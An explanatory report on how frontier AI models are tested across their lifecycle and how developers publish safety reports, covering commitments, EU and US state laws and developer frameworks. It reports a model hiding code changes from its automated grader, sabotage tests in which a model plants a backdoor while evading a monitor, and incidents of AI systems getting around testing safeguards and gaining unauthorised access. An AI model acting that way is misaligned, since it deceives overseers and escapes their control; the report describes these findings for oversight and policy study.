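# Lifecycle Testing and Transparency Reports for Frontier AI Releases

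## The two duties and where they come from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but a very large number of people use them, for tasks ranging from homework to software engineering.

Such a model goes through several stages. In pre-training, the developer (the company that trains the model and decides on its release) trains it on huge quantities of text, code and images, and it learns to predict what comes next. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but behaves erratically. In post-training, the developer turns it into a usable product by training it further on examples of good answers, rewarding it for completing tasks and teaching it to refuse certain requests. The company's staff then usually work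 with the model for a while before anyone outside sees it, a stage known as internal deployment. At release, some developers offer the model as a service, which they can still change or shut off. Others publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which nobody can take back once other people have copied them. After release, the developer keeps updating the model, connects it to new tools, adjusts its safeguards and eventually withdraws it. The span from planning to withdrawal is the model's lifecycle.

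Two duties have developed around this lifecycle. Under the testing duty, a developer checks the model for safety and security at several points between training and withdrawal, much as a carmaker crash-tests a prototype, tests again after changing the brakes, and collects accident reports once the cars are on the road. Under the reporting duty, the developer publishes with each significant release a document describing what the model can do, where it fails, what risks it carries and how it did in the tests.

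The comparison with cars and medicines is imperfect because an authority sets the main requirements for those products and can keep them off the market, whereas the developer of a frontier model mostly chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report.

### From model cards to state law

Reporting is the older idea. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a short document to it. The card would state the model's intended uses and break down its performance by group, because a face-analysis model with a good average score can still fail badly for darker-skinned women, for example. Developers kept the name, but a "model card" or "system card" for a frontier model can now run to hundreds of pages, most of them about dangers the paper did not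 address.

Governments took up both duties in 2023. On 21 July the Biden administration announced voluntary promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the promises explicitly targeted frontier models. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

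The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) already contains both duties. The companies agreed to red-team their major public releases, which means having people try to make a model or its safeguards fail. They would look in particular at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools, self-replication and bias. They also agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases", covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

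In the same document, the White House committed to working with allies on an international code of conduct, and one followed three months later. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency, and its leaders welcomed the resulting code on 30 October 2023 (G7, 2023). The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats whole phrases from the American text, including a remark that offensive cyber capabilities can have useful defensive applications.

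The G7's changes to the American commitments matter more than what it borrowed from them. Companies had promised the US government red-teaming for releases. The G7 asked for testing "at several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle in particular before deployment", plus monitoring afterwards, which turned a check before release into a duty throughout the model's life. On reporting, the G7 called for transparency reports for "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". It dropped the word "public" and the American restriction to models more powerful than anything already released. Read literally, that restriction would have let a company release the second-best model of the day without a report. Neither text defines "significant", and later lawmakers filled the gap in different ways.

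The Hiroshima code is voluntary guidance. It mostly uses "should", and each country may implement it in its own way. The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools, and a Reporting Framework followed on 7 February 2025. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in *Reporting Framework* that 19 companies were in the first batch of responses, which appeared on the OECD's website that April. The responses describe how each company manages risk in general and do not accompany particular releases, so they serve more to monitor the code's use than to fulfil its reporting duty.

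At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the next round of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, along with Samsung, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China, a wider group than Washington had gathered. The signatories promised to assess risks continuously and, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that they also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are developers' standing policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. The commitments therefore strengthened the testing duty and changed the reporting duty from publishing a document about each model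 to publishing one about the company's rules.

The duties gained legal force in 2025. In July, the European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with it. Signatories evaluate their models and send the EU AI Office a confidential Model Report.

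An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener. New York's legislature had passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and amendments have since moved it closer to the California law.

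Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the act as modelled on the laws of California and New York, and quotes Pritzker's complaint that Congress and the president should be passing something similar. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) highlights a requirement those two laws lack, an annual independent audit of a developer's safety practices.

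| Instrument | Date | Who is bound | Force | Testing duty | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Cards for Model Reporting* | 2019 | Nobody; a research proposal | Voluntary | Implied, since a card needs results | Yes, a card for each model |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies, then 15 | Voluntary | Yes, for major public releases | Yes, for significant public releases |
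| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023 | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Voluntary | Yes, at several checkpoints | Yes, for all new significant releases |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Voluntary | Yes, as continuous risk assessment | In part: the safety framework |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | July 2025 | Developers of the most capable models that sign | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it is binding | Yes | Yes, but mainly to the EU AI Office |
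| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Frontier developers, the large ones most heavily | Binding | Yes, as risk assessment under the developer's own framework | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, since amended | Large frontier developers | Binding | Yes, as risk assessment | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Binding | Yes, as risk assessment, with a yearly outside audit | Yes |

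The American statutes mostly require companies to do what the leading ones had already said they would do. The Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) compared nine laws, bills and codes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, which runs to June 2026. It found four obligations in all of them: to adopt a safety framework, to publish it (often with redactions), to assess a model's risks and to mitigate them. It also found that the more demanding state bills had failed, while the ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Still, a company can drop a voluntary promise with perhaps some damage to its reputation, but it breaks the law if it stops publishing the reports that SB 53 requires.

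The agreement is also more limited than the headings suggest. As CSIS points out, the American bills count a risk as catastrophic only at about 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while the EU includes violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm. Two developers could therefore both "assess the risks" of similar models but look for quite different things.

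The United States has no federal statute of this kind. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws. It came closest to a testing duty of its own after April 2026, when Anthropic gave restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered having the government review such models before release. According to CSIS, the executive order it issued in June set up only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access.

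### Why the duties fall on developers

A legislature could instead have required companies to get a licence before training a model. OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for starting with developers' own tests and disclosures. Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month of his veto, and three Californian and Carnegie Endowment scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, led the work.

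Their reasoning starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer can study a model for months before release, run it with its safeguards off and see how it behaves inside the company. Everyone else sees what the developer chooses to show. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with oil companies, which knew a good deal about climate change that they did not fully share, and tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, though they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also had figures from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. The average scores were 47% for risks, 31% for the measures taken against those risks and 15% for the model's effects after release.

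Governments also have to decide early. Bommasani and colleagues borrow the term "evidence dilemma" from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary rules. If it waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave it unprepared or unable to act in time. A duty to test and publish looks attractive because it produces the missing evidence while committing the government to fairly little. The results should show how large the dangers are, so the public and the authorities learn of serious ones sooner.

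The California report, for example, used developers' own system cards for much of its argument that the evidence of risk had grown between its draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. OpenAI had written in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had disclosed in May that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Without such documents, a state government would have had far less evidence to use.

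But the argument works only if the tests measure something real and the reports are honest. Bommasani and colleagues call current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc", and they warn that readers may take a published evaluation as an assurance of safety. They concede that disclosure can also have drawbacks for security and competition. They see transparency as a means, and often an insufficient one, so their slogan is "trust but verify". Developers, who have the expertise, design the tests and disclose the results, while other people get ways to check them, including outside evaluators, legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents after release.

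California enacted the "trust" half of this approach more fully than the "verify" half. In July 2025, a month after the report came out, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but they removed the requirement from the final text. A developer only has to disclose whether it used one. According to CSIS, a similar requirement in New York met fierce opposition and was dropped before the governor signed the bill.

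*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, views SB 53 more favorably. It says the law lets companies design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. But it concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. (Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and contributed to this one, has since moved to Anthropic.) Based on the text of the three state laws, the Illinois audit seems the most serious attempt to supply the missing half.

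### The Call for Control and the Paris declaration

In the autumn of 2026, heads of government took up the duties again in two declarations seven weeks apart. Capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, the leaders gave these events as a reason to act.

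The Call says companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It says governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also says UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

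The Call is firmer than the Hiroshima code on testing before release and vaguer on everything else. It does not include checkpoints during training or after release, or a report for each new model. Its request for "mandatory" testing is also odd, because the companies themselves write the protocols that would contain it. The word makes sense only if governments later require the testing by law, and the Call does not commit its signatories to do so.

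The first published list has 22 names, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Call remained open to others, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries plus the Commission. The first list did not include the United States or China, where most frontier developers are headquartered, or France, Japan or the United Kingdom.

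The second declaration came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November. Companies signed it alongside governments, and its testing duty is correspondingly softer than what governments had asked for in September. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise "across the model lifecycle", which restores the span of the Hiroshima code. But developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices.

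The Paris text goes further than the Call on reporting. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. All the parties agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. Unlike in 2023, the text does not tie disclosure to a significant release or to any date.

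Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is surprising because a full-shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and CSIS's review up to June 2026 found that the idea had lost support and was missing from the newer state bills. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary version of it five months later.

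The published lists of signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' list of 10 November has nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. Late endorsements probably explain the three extra states on the Dutch list, since the Canadian page describes its list as open and still changing, but they do not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list.

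The text also varies slightly between versions. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version does not include verification in this list.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and noted that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Google and Meta had signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024.

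## When a model is tested, from training to withdrawal

The Hiroshima code calls for tests at several checkpoints and the Paris declaration calls for compliance throughout the lifecycle, but neither contains a timetable. The timetables that exist come from the EU Code of Practice, state laws and, for most of the detail, the developers' own safety frameworks.

Developers test four fairly different things. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the worst a model could help someone do, such as produce a pathogen or break into a network. Tests of tendencies examine how the model behaves when nobody tells it to misbehave, for example whether it lies about having finished a task or works around a restriction. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get the finished product to give forbidden help. Security tests mostly examine the company's own defences, because a thief who copies the weights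 can remove most of the safeguards. A weak model can have bad tendencies, and a very capable one can be reasonably safe to release if its safeguards hold, so a developer needs all four kinds of test, at different times.

### Before and during training

Before training there is no model to test, so developers forecast by training much smaller models with the same recipe and extrapolating. This works well for a model's average error in predicting text, but much less well for a specific ability, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment. Anthropic had this difficulty under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, which called for a sixfold "scaling buffer". Roughly, the tests had to give warning before a model reached a dangerous level, with a safety margin measured in compute. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it had not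 designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It relied instead on observed trends and rough estimates.

The legal and security work at this stage is more settled. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations of training compute. Since companies budget compute in advance, the notice will often be due before training ends. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) then gives a signatory four weeks to confirm its safety framework. Security also has to be ready early, because weights can be stolen long before there is a product. Companies hire outside specialists to attempt break-ins and simulate thefts by insiders. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 also included fake model weights that would raise an alarm if anyone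 touched them. The results of such tests help a company decide whether its defences are good enough for the model it is about to train, before it has spent most of the money.

During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, and can test any of them. Most of these tests are automated question sets, programming tasks, and hacking exercises on a sealed-off computer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested the final model and two partly trained snapshots for dangerous capabilities, according to a system card passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

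If a snapshot scores worryingly high halfway through training, the developer has some weeks to build safeguards. Snapshots are also useful because tests of the final model can understate its abilities, since refusal training makes it decline questions it could have answered. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" variants, which have had little or no refusal training. A low score on a snapshot is weaker evidence than a high one, because a half-trained model may have the relevant knowledge but be unable to use it in a long task, and further training may fix that quickly.

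Training also brings out tendencies such as cheating, which occurs in some of the model's millions of attempts at tasks. In some training exercises, Anthropic's staff saw Claude hide changes to code from the automated system that graded its work. They used records of such sessions to build a test, in which they asked the model to summarise what it had done and counted how often it mentioned the hidden changes unprompted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 96.2% of the time, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its system cards (Anthropic, 2026). A developer that finds such cheating can repair the grader, change what it rewards or remove some of the training tasks, all of which are much easier before the model is finished.

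### Before internal deployment

A new frontier model can cause harm before it is released, because staff use it on the company's own systems, often with fewer restrictions than customers will face. The model writes code that will train its successor, and it may also help with the tests used to decide whether that successor is safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, treats this as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by an AI system. A model with goals its developer did not intend could tamper with how the next model is trained, or with the evidence about its safety. To measure the ability to do such things, Anthropic gives a model an ordinary job and also tells it to do something harmful on the side, for example to install a backdoor (a secret means of entry) in some software. An automated monitor tries to catch it. On one such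 test, with the model's written reasoning hidden from the monitor, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 only 6%, partly because Haiku often declined to try. These figures show what a model can do when given the side task, but not whether it would choose to do it, so a company needs the tests of tendencies as well.

Internal use can also speed up AI development itself. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this, which is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A doubled pace fits two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. The evidence for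 a doubling is how much faster the company's own research is going, which no set of questions given to a model the week before its release can establish. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central estimate, which does not include customers' use of the models, is just under a doubling, and the upper end is well over it.

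Theft is a simpler danger. An unreleased model's weights are worth as much to a thief as a released model's, and perhaps more.

Before internal deployment, a developer should mainly test the model's tendencies, its ability to act covertly, and the company's own monitoring and restrictions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a review process before internal deployment, automated monitoring of internal use, isolated environments for training and testing, and review of code changes. One heading pairs the released Claude Mythos 5 with a model called only "Model 2", which was presumably still unreleased. At this stage, the developer decides who in the company may use the model, with what permissions and under what supervision.

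Anthropic's rules for reporting on internal models are looser than its list of measures might suggest. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misalignment or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of every model it has already analysed publicly. Because the 30 days run from the company's determination, staff could already have been using the model for weeks. If the company decides that the increase in risk is not significant, it does not have to publish an analysis under this rule. Its regular Risk Reports must at least include any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

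Other developers have also moved to cover internal use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Google DeepMind previously carried out safety reviews before public launches, and in September 2025 it extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research.

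California's SB 53 made part of this a legal requirement from January 2026. The law defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10^26 operations. Such a company must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its assessments before it deploys a model or begins to use it extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. Illinois's SB 315 also requires summaries of internal-use assessments for a state agency, with the same three-month default.

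These summaries are probably the most novel part of the two laws, since they cover a period in which the public may not know that a model exists. They are limited, though, because the agency receives only the developer's summary of its own assessment, and California exempts that summary from public-records requests. Three months between summaries is also a long time at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within about nine weeks in the summer of 2026, so a model could go through its whole period of internal use between two summaries. The state would then learn of the risks only once the public had access to the model.

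### Before release

The most extensive testing comes before release. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter*, before a signatory puts a covered model on the EU market, it must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before release.

This round includes trials with people as well as automated tests. Developers use such trials, for example, to find out whether a model could help create new biological weapons. In an exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 model, experts worked with the model for up to 16 hours on difficult problems, one of them involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants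 in the bacteriophage scenario said that they could not have finished in the time without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, and the model repeatedly misjudged which technical details mattered. Such a trial gives a much better idea of practical danger than a biology quiz would, but it needs dozens of scarce specialists.

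Testers usually want the model both with and without its safeguards. For a June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a version without guardrails that it called "railfree". The unguarded version gives a better estimate of what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights, while the guarded version is closer to what an ordinary customer gets.

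The company then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. It can set different terms for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

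### After release, after a change and at withdrawal

Once a model is public, millions of people try things the testers did not think of. Developers watch for misuse, pay outsiders to report ways around the safeguards, and collect incident reports. The EU Code calls this post-market monitoring and requires signatories to use the findings in their assessments. At this stage the safeguards need more frequent tests than the model does, because a trick for getting past the filters can spread within hours, while the weights of a given version stay the same.

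Incidents can also change a developer's view of models it has already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low. (Alignment risk here means the risk that a model acts in ways the company did not intend.) Weeks later, in its August Risk Report, the company raised its estimate for its models from very low to low, explaining that recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Anthropic had not retrained the models, but the incidents were evidence that its earlier assessment had been too confident. It gave the same low rating to the models it released that autumn.

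A developer can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, by connecting it to new tools or letting it compute for longer on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but runs several lines of computation in parallel. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats the ordinary version's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Under the EU Code, if a signatory deliberately changes a model so much that its earlier justification no longer holds, it must finish a new assessment before it offers the changed version on the market. The laws differ on whether such a change also requires a new public report.

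Withdrawal is the least developed stage. When a developer switches off a model it hosts, customers can no longer misuse it, and there is little left to test in its behaviour. But the weights still exist, so the EU Code keeps its security requirements in force until the signatory securely deletes the weights or makes them public. Those requirements could last a very long time, since Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover publicly deployed models and certain internal ones, so a withdrawn model is no longer automatically included. A sensible check at withdrawal would confirm who still has access, whether the stored copies are secure, and whether customers are moving to a safer alternative or to one without safeguards. Developers that publish a model's weights have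 to rely almost entirely on tests done before release.

### What sets off a new round

A developer could retest on a fixed schedule, after a given increase in compute, after a measured gain in ability, or in response to an event such as a change of safeguards or an incident. A fixed schedule misses a sudden jump in ability between tests, and a compute threshold misses improvements that come from better methods. A developer can measure a gain in ability only by running tests, and it learns of an incident only after something has gone wrong. The main frameworks therefore combine several of these triggers.

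| Framework | Calendar | Compute or capability | Change, incident or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Updated Model Report at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models | Lighter tests at trigger points the signatory sets, for example by training compute | Material change in the model or its use; serious incident or near miss; a major advance in testing methods |
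| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Report every three to six months | Separate analysis when a released model is significantly more capable than all those already analysed | Analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No fixed interval | Every frontier model intended for release; updates with an unexpectedly large gain | Major change in how people can use a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights |
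| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | "Regularly", with no number | Any model that may show an exceptional increase in capability | Large-scale internal deployment of a model at a critical level for AI research |

The EU Code is the most complete of these, but it leaves the most important numbers to the companies that sign it. It lists possible trigger points for lighter tests, including elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the computation used for each answer, and the tools the model can use. Each company chooses among them and must justify its choice in its framework. A company that tests after every doubling of compute and one that tests after every tenfold increase could both comply, if the AI Office accepts their reasons.

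The six-month rule also has exceptions. A signatory need not update the report if the model has not changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as a suitable reference model. People can discover new abilities in an unchanged model, so the first exception is reasonable only because incidents and advances in testing also trigger updates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were to start on 2 August 2026, so there has been very little time to see whether these requirements work.

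Developers' frameworks used to contain firmer numbers. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having had twice the compute. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. The 2.x versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

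There were good reasons to move away from these multiples, since much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning after pre-training and from letting models think for longer, and nobody knows exactly how to convert either into ordinary training compute. But outsiders could at least argue about whether a model had passed a fourfold increase. The current wording in Anthropic's policy, "significantly more capable", depends on the company's own judgement, and so does the finding that starts its 30-day clock. The new triggers probably track danger better than the old ones did, but they are harder to enforce. Only the calendar requirements remain fixed, so they have become more important.

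Version 3.4 of the policy also sets deadlines mostly for analysis and publication, and lets Anthropic decide when to run the underlying tests. This may matter little in practice, because Anthropic would struggle to publish a credible analysis of a much stronger model without new test results.

### One model through the stages

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its system card on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and two months after Opus 5, its direct predecessor. In the executive summary of the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic describes its tests as pre-deployment evaluations and groups them by area of risk. The summary has no timeline, so the order of events has to come partly from other documents.

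The summary does not cover the earliest stages. It contains no forecast from before training, no comparison of partly trained snapshots like the one for Opus 4.6, and no date for when staff began using the model.

Internal use appears only indirectly. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its researchers, and that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. For alignment risk, it refers readers to the August Risk Report, which came out before Opus 5.5. This is consistent with the company's policy of publishing Risk Reports at intervals rather than with each release. A reader who wants to know how Anthropic supervised Opus 5.5 internally therefore has to assume that the August practices still applied.

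METR (2026) reports that it tested Opus 5.5 through an interface that Anthropic provided for 10 business days. Counting back from 22 September, METR must have had access by about 8 September, a week after the release of Mythos 5.1. It wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a set of problems in conceptual argument. An outside group therefore examined a risk of internal use before the public had access, but it did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had kept to its own thresholds.

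The stage just before release is the one the card documents well, and for several risks the summary connects the result to a decision:

- On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to give significant help with known weapons but not as a substitute for the rare experts needed to design new ones. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of its weaknesses. Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.
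- In cybersecurity, the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every test reported in the card. Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack, but temporarily widened the safety margin on its filters, which means that they block more harmless requests as well.
- As an agent tested without the extra safeguards of the finished product, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. On 61 harmful coding requests, each run ten times, it refused 81.0%, against 88.5% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic.
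- For tendencies, the main test was an automated audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios, the figure given by Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. The model achieved the best results of any that Anthropic had tested. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company adds that it had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

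The last point shows the lifecycle working as intended, since problems with earlier models were used to test a later one. The agent results are less reassuring, because the model had the best audit scores but also the lowest refusal rate on malicious requests. Which result matters more to a reader will depend on whether they worry more about the model or about its users.

This card was published on release day, so it does not cover anything that happened afterwards, and its summary includes no plan for withdrawal. In the card, Anthropic calls the wider margin on its cyber filters temporary and says it is working to reduce false alarms. When it narrows the margin, it should test the filters again, because the launch results will no longer describe the product. The capability results will still be valid. As a signatory of the EU Code, Anthropic should also have prepared a confidential Model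 Report.

### The cost of testing again

Anthropic released Opus 5, the 5.1 pair, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the 5.2 pair between late July and mid-November 2026, six releases in about 16 weeks. Running every test on each release, including the trials with biologists, would have required a large standing pool of experts and a lot of compute, and would have delayed some releases. Delays cost money in a competitive market and can keep a safer model from replacing a worse one.

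Rushing evaluations can make them less informative. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It had used the extra time to get better performance out of the model, which made the results more informative. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. One careful round is probably more useful than two hurried ones, provided that something catches a sudden jump in capability between rounds, though this conclusion is also convenient for a developer.

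The EU Code lets signatories use lighter, automated tests at the trigger points without meeting the full standard for evaluations, and widen the assessment if the results look worrying. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, presents the sequence as a timeline of light tests early on, a full assessment before the model reaches the market, and monitoring afterwards. The Code also lets signatories keep the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

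Developers also reduce testing by reusing results from similar models. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's combined capability index, slightly below Opus 5.5's 169.12. Since Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's higher thresholds for biological weapons or automated research, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not either. For Haiku 5.5, which is smaller still, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests and skipped those with human experts and participants.

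This reuse is sensible for capabilities, with some exceptions. A model with a lower overall score can still do better on a particular task. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was one part of one biology test. Anthropic also found that Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, and the company would not have known either result without running the test. Reuse is much harder to defend for tendencies, because a less capable model can still act in ways nobody intended. Anthropic makes this point itself, and it tested Haiku's alignment separately.

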